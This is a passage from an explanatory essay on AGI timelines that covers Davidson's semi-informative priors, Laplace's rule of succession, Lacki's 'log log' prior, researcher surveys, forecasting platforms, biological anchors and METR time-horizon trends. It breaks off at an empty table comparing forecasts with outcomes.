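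A learner also needs suitable starting assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed to treat a shape in one corner of a picture much like the same shape in another. Guerzhoy notes that nobody may ever find biases that work for AGI, but nobody has proved that they don't exist. Children are good evidence that they do, because they start with biases that let them learn human behaviour from about twenty years of experience. But evolution took a very long time to produce those biases, and engineers have to find suitable ones themselves.

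The objection also undermines the idea that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Perfect data made her task easier, but having to deal with any distribution may have made it far harder. Even a sound proof would cover only *human-like* behaviour learned from samples. An AGI has to match what people can achieve, but it might do that while behaving quite unlike them, or learn partly by trial and error.

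Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to point to the success of current AI. They answered that calling its performance human-level would be a mistake, and that this performance can't scale up. Van Rooij and Guest were still describing AI systems as decoys in 2026. But performance has kept rising since 2024, for instance on the paid freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. This doesn't refute a theorem about ever larger problems, but it also gives no sign of the barrier.

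Guerzhoy shows only that this proof doesn't establish that human behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is easy, and nobody has shown that it is.

### What if NP-hard problems are easier than they look?

The proof also relies on an unproven assumption about computation. P is the class of problems that can be solved efficiently, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. If P and NP were the same, every problem in NP could be solved efficiently, and the NP-hardness of AI-by-Learning would no longer show that it is intractable. Because the learner draws random samples, the proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that even methods that make random choices can't solve every problem in NP efficiently. Most experts believe this, but the theorem is still conditional on it.

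In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a related and much bolder conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a standard NP problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ or 1.1ⁿ. Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a computer had checked the proof. 3-SAT therefore has an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. That time can still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, and whether P equals NP remains open.

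So the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is unaffected, because it never relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their conclusion about the next few decades is more vulnerable, because it depends on how much time an NP-hard problem takes. The table compares three growth rates on a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. The middle rate is an invented example that falls between the other two, not the running time of the new algorithm.

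| Steps needed | *n* = 2,500 | *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | Far less than a second | Far less than a second |
| 2 to the power √*n* | About a thousandth of a second | About 40,000 years |
| 2ⁿ | About 10⁷²⁷ years | About 10²⁹⁸⁵ years |

A problem that grows at the middle rate is formally intractable but can still be easy at the sizes people care about. Anyone arguing from NP-hardness to "astronomically unlikely" has to show that the growth is steep and that human situations are large enough for it to matter. The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to be the natural starting point for such an argument, but it can no longer be used that way.

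None of this affects Guerzhoy's objection. If the missing assumption about NP were proved, the theorem would hold unconditionally, but it would still be about arbitrary data.

### The assumption that connects the mathematics to people

The arguments for and against the possibility of AGI each start from something well established, but need a further premise to connect it with real people, brains or data.

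| Argument | What is well established | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose, against | A consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency | Mathematicians can establish theirs |
| Landgrebe and Smith, against | Nobody can predict many complex systems in detail | A machine needs such predictions to be intelligent |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, against | If NP-hard problems are intractable, no efficient method learns every distribution | Human behaviour is one of the hard distributions |
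| Deutsch, for | One computer can run any program, given enough time and memory | Some program can simulate living brain tissue closely enough |
| Evolution, for | Evolution produced human intelligence once | It didn't need extraordinary luck |

Deutsch's assumption is less doubtful than the one Lucas and Penrose need. His fits everything physicists know about matter at ordinary temperatures, whereas theirs is that mathematicians can tell whether their own axioms are consistent, which Frege failed to do. Opponents of AGI also have more to prove, because they must rule out every method anyone could devise, while a single working method is enough to show that AGI is possible. Proponents lose that advantage when they claim that people will build AGI soon, because then someone has to find the method in time.

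None of these assumptions is a theorem, but evidence can bear on most of them. A simulated mouse that learned like a real one would be strong evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's view. If AI systems stopped improving no matter how much data and computing power they had, that would be some evidence that human behaviour is as hard to learn as van Rooij and colleagues believe.

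## How much should decades without success lower the odds?

Researchers have been trying to build general AI since the Dartmouth summer project of 1956. Even without a proof that it is impossible, seventy years of failure might be a reason to think that it is, or at least that it won't arrive soon. How strong a reason depends on what someone expected at the start, and the basic method for working this out is more than two centuries old.

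### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He supposed that each day has the same unknown chance *p* of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. His rule of succession follows from these assumptions. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

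(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule gives the same result as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure before she began. After three sunrises in three days, she puts the probability of another the next day at 4/5, whereas dividing successes by trials would make her certain. Laplace knew that the rule suits only someone ignorant of astronomy, since anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident.

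Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt at AGI gives 64 failures, so the chance of success in the following year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more years of failure is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20 percent.

However, the same rule gave AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. Davidson (2021) objects in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, which people could have known in 1956. The early odds also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the chance of success within ten years is 83 percent, and with one-month trials it is 99 percent.

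Sixty-four failures don't fully correct this early optimism. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is past failure. The rule doesn't consider how difficult such projects generally are. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building that has stood for a month will stand for about another month, which ignores the fact that most buildings last much longer.

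### Davidson's four choices

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned each year only how much effort and computing power had gone into AI and that AGI didn't exist yet. He asks what probability of AGI this person should have reached by 2021. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. This standard is stricter than matching an ordinary adult.

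His method generalises Laplace's rule, and anyone who uses it has to make four choices:

- When the trials begin. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- What counts as a trial, such as a year or a given increase in research effort.
- The first-trial probability, which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds.
- How quickly to change one's mind after failures. Davidson sets this with a number of "virtual successes", the successes that the observer treats herself as having already seen.

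If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 ÷ (*N* + *n* ÷ *v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Suppose instead that the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson considers the drop to 1/600 much too large and the drop to 1/105 much too small, so he prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* also means an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 trials.

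The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimated it from the records of other projects. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successful advances, which took a median of 75 years. His optimistic estimate gave AGI a 50% chance within fifty years of research, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/50. But his list leaves out failures, as do the famous precedents for AGI, so he also made a conservative estimate of 1/300.

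His other comparisons gave similar figures. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he put the yearly chance of AGI below 1/130. Data from AI Impacts suggested that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

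### Sixty-four failed years

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the year after 64 failed years is 1/364. The chance of failing for another 16 years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4 percent.

In general, after *n* failures the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is

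*k* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

The table uses this formula to compare what someone would have expected from the first 16 years of research with what they should have expected from the 16 years after 2020.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years | Chance in 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
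| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failures cut Laplace's figure by almost four fifths, but hardly change the figure for someone who started at 1/1,000, because that person already expected to wait more than 64 years. Low odds for 2036 therefore come mainly from a low starting estimate in 1956.

The starting date has a modest effect on the estimate unless ancient years count as much as modern ones. If the trials began in 2000, when Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, the estimate rises from 4.2 percent to 4.8 percent. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since civilisation began. Counting every year since then equally gives only 0.2 percent, but a year in the Bronze Age contributed very little to technology. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological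 progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 3 percent.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI offers a better chance of developing AGI than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI would take, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 should count as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

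Overall research effort in the United States had grown by about 4.3 percent a year, while AI research, judging by the number of published papers, had grown by about 11 percent. At the faster rate, each year contains about two and a half times as many trials, so the 64 years of failure count as about 159 ordinary years and the next 16 as about 40. The formula then gives 40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 39), or 8 percent. Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but for someone who started at 1/300, the added chances matter more.

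Computing power had grown much faster still. Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He started the count with the computation a dollar could buy in 1956 and ended it with the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million. By then a dollar bought about 100 billion times as much computation, so the amount used had doubled about 59 times. He then considered two levels of spending on the largest system in 2036. Spending $100 million would add about 11 doublings, and spending $100 billion would add about 21.

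To turn these doublings into a probability, Davidson had to guess how much computing power matters compared with research. If five doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of total research effort, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7 percent with the lower spending and 13 percent with the higher. Companies passed the lower spending level within a few years, so the 13 percent estimate now looks more relevant. He also made three estimates based on the computation in a growing brain or in the whole evolution of nervous systems. Averaging all his estimates gave him 15 percent.

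He gave the three ways of counting equal weight and allowed a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, which led to central estimates of 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. His most cautious inputs gave 1 and 5 percent, and his most aggressive ones gave 18 and 35 percent. He calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would drop from 8 to 4.6 percent, partly because five of the sixteen years would have passed.

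### What if AGI is impossible?

The formulas so far assume that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. To drop that assumption, one can give some initial probability to the view that no amount of effort will produce it, and revise that probability with Bayes' rule as failures accumulate.

Suppose the initial probability that AGI is impossible is 10 percent. If it is impossible, seventy years of failure, from 1956 to 2026, were certain. If it is possible, the chance of seventy failures in a row depends on the first-trial probability. The calculation again uses one virtual success, which in mathematical terms means that the uncertainty about *p* follows a beta distribution whose first parameter is 1. The chance of seventy failures is then

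(*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* + 69)

If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of so many failures is 299/369, or 81 percent, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81), or about 12 percent. If the first-trial probability is 1/10, the chance of so many failures is 9/79, or 11 percent, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises to about 49 percent.

| First-trial probability, if AGI is possible | Chance of 70 failures, if AGI is possible | Probability that AGI is impossible, starting from 10% |
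|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 89% |
| 1/10 | 11% | 49% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 93% | 11% |

Decades of failure should greatly lower the odds only for people who expected early success. Moravec, who thought in 1976 that machines might equal people by the next decade, had good reason to reconsider by 1990, while someone who had always expected the work to take centuries had almost none. A sceptic who says that seventy years of failure show AGI to be impossible is therefore assuming that, if it were possible, it would have arrived about as soon as the early optimists expected.

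After seventy failures, an optimist who began at 1/10 should still give AGI about a 6 percent chance of arriving in the next ten years, even after allowing for a 49 percent chance that it is impossible. For someone who began at 1/300, the figure is about 2 percent. We also can't tell from seventy failures whether a task is impossible or would take a million years, since that many failures were nearly certain either way.

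All these calculations assume that nobody has built AGI yet. Anyone whose definition of AGI already covers an existing system should count failures only up to the year that system appeared, and then count a success.

### Lacki's prior for alien intelligence

The astronomer Brian Lacki faced a similar problem with the chance that intelligent life evolves on a suitable planet, which is the unknown in the big numbers argument. His range of possibilities was much wider. A prior for that chance has to allow for extremely small values without making them certain in advance.

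Lacki starts from the number of conditions that a planet must meet to produce intelligent life. If there are *C* independent conditions and each holds on half of all planets, the chance that a planet meets them all is 1 in 2 to the power *C*. That is 1/1,024 for ten conditions and about one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Optimists think that only a few conditions matter, while pessimists think that thousands do. Lacki therefore treats each order of magnitude of *C* as equally likely, so that 10 to 100 conditions is as probable as 100 to 1,000. Because *C* is proportional to the logarithm of the chance, this spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of a logarithm, hence the name "log log" prior.

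The prior also needs a lower limit. For his best estimate, Lacki uses the number of possible genomes as long as the human one. With about 3 billion positions and four possible letters at each, there are 4 to the power 3 billion, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 4 billion. He takes the chance of intelligence to be no worse than hitting one genome at random. If *M* is the number of rocky planets in the observable universe, about 5 × 10²⁰, and *S* is that logarithm, the probability that aliens exist there is approximately

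ln(1 + ln *M*) ÷ ln(1 + *S*)

This is 3.9 ÷ 22.1, or 18 percent. The double logarithms limit the effect of even enormous changes to the assumptions. Lacki got 1.4 percent when he replaced the number of genomes with the number of possible states of the observable universe, and 47 percent when he counted only the basic shapes of proteins and allowed life a vast number of separate chances to begin.

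A more familiar approach treats every power of ten as equally likely for the chance itself. If that chance could be anything from 1 down to one in 10 to the power of a billion, only about 21 of the billion powers of ten make aliens likely in the observable universe. The prior probability of aliens is then about 2 in 100 million, so someone who chose this prior to express ignorance would start out almost certain that we are alone.

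Such a person is also very hard to persuade. Suppose astronomers report an alien signal. For simplicity, assume they were certain to detect one if aliens exist, and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting one by mistake if they don't. Someone who started at 18 percent should now be more than 99.9 percent sure that aliens exist. Someone who started at 2 in 100 million should still put the probability at only about 0.02 percent, and conclude that the astronomers made a mistake. With Lacki's prior, evidence can still change a person's mind, because the prior never makes aliens so improbable that an ordinary error is always the better explanation.

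Lacki suggests that people could construct similar priors for other rare and complex phenomena. But the discoveries needed for AGI combine differently from the conditions on a planet. A planet has to meet all its conditions by luck, so each extra one halves its chances, whereas researchers keep what they have learned. If AGI needs a hundred discoveries and each takes a year on average, the whole task takes about a hundred years, not 2 to the power 100. This holds only if researchers can recognise a useful discovery before the whole system works, but they often can. Lacki's warning that a prior can look modest and still settle the question before any evidence arrives does apply to AGI.

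### Does the prior decide the answer?

Davidson's results also depend heavily on the prior. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/3,000 cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12 percent to about 0.5 percent, and he concedes that choosing a value requires highly subjective judgement.

Other ways of expressing ignorance have the same weakness. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AGI takes 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years of research on average. After seventy years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is about 2.4 percent. If the list continues by factors of ten up to a billion years, the chance falls to about 0.8 percent. The two estimates use the same evidence and differ only because of where the list ends.

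Davidson's investigation left him suspicious of priors chosen for their simplicity or symmetry, and he recommends basing them on comparable cases instead. This helps only to the extent that the cases are comparable. He considers whether his method would give too much credit to the search for the philosopher's stone, and answers that he would assign such a project a lower first-trial probability, an earlier starting date and a higher initial probability of being impossible. AGI gets more favorable inputs because a serious scientific field is trying to build it, most experts think it feasible in principle, and human beings are an existence proof. His inputs therefore already include the a priori arguments for AGI, and adding those arguments to his output would count them twice.

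### Years of research are not coin tosses

*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, identifies a sequence of independent trials as an assumption of Davidson's model. Coin tosses are independent and alike, but researchers in 2020 used what others had discovered in 1990. A reader's comment on the version posted to the LessWrong forum rejects the idea of a "first trial" altogether. The commenter sees no clear-cut event that could count as one, no sensible probability for it, and no connection between it and the success of later trials, and calls the result useless.

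Part of this objection is easy to answer. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25 percent chance of AGI within the first hundred years of research, and an even chance within 299. Someone who finds a probability for the first year meaningless can start from either of those figures and get the same forecasts. Davidson similarly says that one can treat the model simply as a way of spreading probability over the total effort required. But the commenter can still ask why anyone should accept 25 percent for the first century, and the only answer is the set of comparisons that Davidson himself called weak.

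Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These models make success in the first years very unlikely, which is more realistic. If the chance of success in the first hundred years is kept at 25 percent, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent with one achievement to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. The figures stay close together because Davidson assumes only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020, and it could have been the only one left.

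Information about how much remains to be done can change the estimate far more. Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of success by 2036. If AGI requires three independent achievements, each still missing after 64 years of failure, the rule gives each one a 20 percent chance, and the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Conversely, someone who learned that researchers had recently completed most of the necessary steps should expect AGI much sooner than the count of failed years suggests. Davidson's isolated observer has neither kind of information. She would count 2020 as the sixty-fourth failure whether the best AI system that year could write an essay or only play draughts.

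## How do forecasts from evidence differ, and how have both kinds done?

Davidson's isolated observer knew how much effort had gone into AI but nothing about what AI systems could do. Most forecasters also use evidence of what the systems can do. They ask researchers, pool the guesses of many people, project the growth of computing power, or extrapolate from test results. Sarma and colleagues compared these methods in their 2026 review for the RAND Corporation. The expected date of AGI had moved earlier under every method, but none has a track record on AGI itself because so few forecasts about it have reached their target dates.

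### Asking researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a large survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when machines would be able, without help, to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is much stricter than matching ordinary adults. The combined forecast from 1,714 answers was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the 2022 round, the corresponding dates were 2029 and 2060.

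Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To get a single date from these answers, analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 90, 50 and 4 percent. The average is 48 percent, so the averaged curve reaches 50 percent soon after 2050. If the first person says 60 percent instead of 90, the average drops to 38 percent and the date moves later, although the middle respondent still gives a 50 percent chance by 2050.

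The wording of the question matters even more. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the forecast from 2047 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues link the delay to adoption by businesses, but both questions told respondents to consider only feasibility. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. The two dates should have been almost the same, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Sarma and colleagues also say that different phrasings of the same definition shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

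Earlier surveys used somewhat different definitions, so the dates in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Survey | Year with even odds | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | About 27 to 38 |
| 2016 | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The oldest of these comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose respondents also gave a 90% chance by 2075. The figures for 2016 and 2019 come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). That study also surveyed people from the 2016 group again three years later and found that their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076 while AI was improving.

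Then the predicted date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. Researchers had known about language models for years, so it's a little surprising that they changed their minds at about the same time as everyone else. Their expertise apparently helped them predict dates less than one might hope.

### Paying people to be right

Forecasting platforms collect predictions from anyone and reward accuracy with points or money. One simple rule penalizes a forecaster by the square of her error. If she thinks an event has a 70 percent chance and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she says 100 percent instead, it rises to 0.3. She therefore does best by reporting the probability she believes.

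On Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting platforms, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that platforms react to news faster than annual surveys and have good records on precise, short-term questions. Questions about AGI are neither precise nor obviously short-term, and a penalty that won't arrive until 2070 gives forecasters in 2020 little incentive to be accurate. Platforms also have to define AGI by checkable events, which usually makes the definition easier to meet, so their dates tend to be earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

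Skill at forecasting short-term questions may not transfer to the question of whether artificial general intelligence is possible. In a tournament on existential risks, superforecasters (people with the best records on questions such as elections and wars) and subject experts still disagreed substantially after debating AI for months.

### Brains and evolution as yardsticks

Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI requires and then calculate when someone will be able to afford it. Nobody knows how much is required, so Ajeya Cotra based her estimates on comparisons with biology in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She was forecasting AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

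Cotra's lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. Her highest was the computation performed over the evolution of nervous systems, around 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's least demanding model of a neuron gives a similar total, since 10³⁴ operations a second for a year is about 3 × 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on the computation needed to train an artificial neural network roughly as powerful as a brain. She then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets, and reached even odds around 2050.

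The table shows how such a model turns a requirement into a waiting time. It assumes that the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ operations, a round number chosen for illustration. Fivefold growth a year is within the range that Sarma and colleagues report for leading models since 2010. The slower growth, tenfold every 6.7 years, is the long-run rate of improvement in ordinary computers that Shulman and Bostrom cited.

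| Operations required | Wait at fivefold growth a year | Wait at tenfold growth every 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 6 years | 27 years |
| 10³⁵ | 13 years | 60 years |
| 10⁴¹ | 21 years | 100 years |

Growth has been so fast largely because companies kept spending more, and no company can increase its budget fivefold every year for two decades. The date therefore depends on how long the fast growth lasts and how much computing power is required. Estimates of the brain's computing power alone differ by orders of magnitude.

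Cotra's central date turned out to be too late by her own method, because algorithms improved and training runs grew faster than she had assumed. Sarma and colleagues cite an update of such models with newer data that gives a central estimate of around 2030.

Two of this forecast's yardsticks come from the a priori arguments and share their weaknesses. The upbringing figure puts a number on the existence proof, and the evolution figure puts one on the argument from evolution. The evolution figure is an upper limit only if intelligence didn't need extraordinary luck to evolve on Earth. Both figures also assume that enough computation, with suitable training, will produce general intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues say has not been demonstrated. In the one partial test of that assumption so far, training runs passed 10²⁴ operations several years ago, and few people called the results AGI.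 That counts against the lowest yardstick, but Cotra had given it only 5 percent of the weight.

Davidson built a model in 2023 that adds a feedback loop. AI that does part of the research speeds up the development of the next AI, which can then do more of it. Under a wide range of assumptions, AI in the model went from slightly helping researchers to being able to replace them in only a few years. The result depends largely on how quickly AI can take over research tasks, and in 2023 there was hardly any data on that.

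### Extending the line

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each task, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of tasks that take people 10 hours. It fails half of the 40-hour tasks, so a horizon of one working week doesn't mean the model can replace a worker for a week.

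From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Sarma and colleagues calculated that AI agents would manage week-long projects in the late 2020s if this trend held, but could do so by late 2026 or early 2027 if a recent acceleration continued. The acceleration did continue. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November 2026 update put recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

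A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week, so going from a week to a year takes 5.6 doublings. If the trend continues, models would get there in mid-2028 with a doubling every 3.6 months, or in early 2030 with one every seven months.

It is harder to know what the line measures. METR's own post on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The original tasks had become too short, so METR added some that it estimates would take people far longer. It also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the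 tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A plausible reason for the difference is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct results. This is easy when a computer can check a program or a proof, and hard when nobody will know for years whether a research direction was good. Hong (2026) found a similar gap in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI ability.

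In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on coding tasks. They collected more than 60,000 assessments by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based work tasks. Models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent in spring 2024 to more than 70 percent by summer 2025. If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates on most text-based tasks to reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough.

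Even with these data, a forecaster has to choose the shape of the trend. The success rate rose from 60 to 70 percent in 15 months, or 8 percentage points a year, and a straight line at that rate gives an impossible success rate of more than 100 percent before 2030. The forecaster can instead assume that the odds of success, which rose from 1.5 to about 2.3 in the same period, keep growing by the same percentage each year. The odds then reach about 11.5 by the start of 2030, a success rate of 92 percent. Both methods fit the two data points equally well.

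### Is there a barrier ahead?

Forecasters who extend a trend in past results assume that nothing will stop it before it reaches the level they care about. The trend line contains no information about obstacles beyond those results. Its past steadiness gives them some reason for the assumption, but the same reason would have applied to any steady trend just before it stopped.

Extending the trend line to human-level intelligence relies partly on a plausibility argument, which often goes unstated. If ordinary matter in a skull can reach that level, the laws of physics don't set a ceiling below it, so there is no obvious reason for the line to stop short. Someone who accepts Landgrebe and Smith's view of complex systems could look at the same data and expect the line to flatten. Practical barriers are also possible. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the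 stock of good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. They also describe the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that models which learn by predicting text can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an adequate model of the world.

Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, show how much judgement goes into turning a trend into a date. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Part of the reason was new data. But a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also impressed him, so he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would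 need from three years to one. If time horizons double steadily every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the group had come to think that this way of using time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to track how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubled every six months, it would reach 4 after a year and a half, and engineers would work five times as fast as they would without AI. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but somebody still has to choose how large the speedup must be before human engineers no longer matter.

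### Fifty years of dates

People gave dates long before such data existed. Donald Michie polled the audience at a lecture series in London in 1972, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more. Their estimate was reasonable, but several prominent individuals made bolder ones. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any person would exist by 2000. In 1996, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted runaway machine intelligence by 2021, though he later disowned the estimate.

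*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the best-known study of such predictions. It covers 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these 95 to a single year and compared it with the year of the prediction. The predicted dates differed by many decades. Predictions most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s.

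Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, and people still repeat this finding. Grace found in 2016 that the spreadsheet column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts actually recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and they agreed with her. Their data therefore don't show whether experts predict AI better than other people.

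Sarma and colleagues call the tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away "moving horizon" bias, and warn that the evidence for it is limited. The large surveys don't fit this pattern well. From 2016 to 2022, respondents gave AGI even odds of arriving within about 40 years, and the date stayed close to 2060 instead of retreating. Only the 2023 result falls in the range of 15 to 25 years. The bias may be more common among people who volunteer a prediction than among those who answer a questionnaire, since predicting that AI will arrive after one's own death attracts little attention.

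Chalmers was more careful, using his emulation argument to conclude only that AI will arrive within centuries. In the same paper he gave his own expectations, which didn't come from the argument. He would be surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought it somewhat more likely than not by 2100. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he considered projections of computing power a poor guide.

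He probably underestimated the importance of computing power. Two years after his paper, a neural network learned to label photographs well using a learning method from the 1980s, more data and faster chips. New algorithms have also mattered a great deal since. Forecasts that now centre on dates before 2040 suggest that he will be surprised, but his deadline is still more than 13 years away. His prediction hasn't failed unless one of today's systems already counts as human-level.

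### Todd's scorecard

Forecasts about particular abilities can be checked much sooner. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what the company heads promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

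| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
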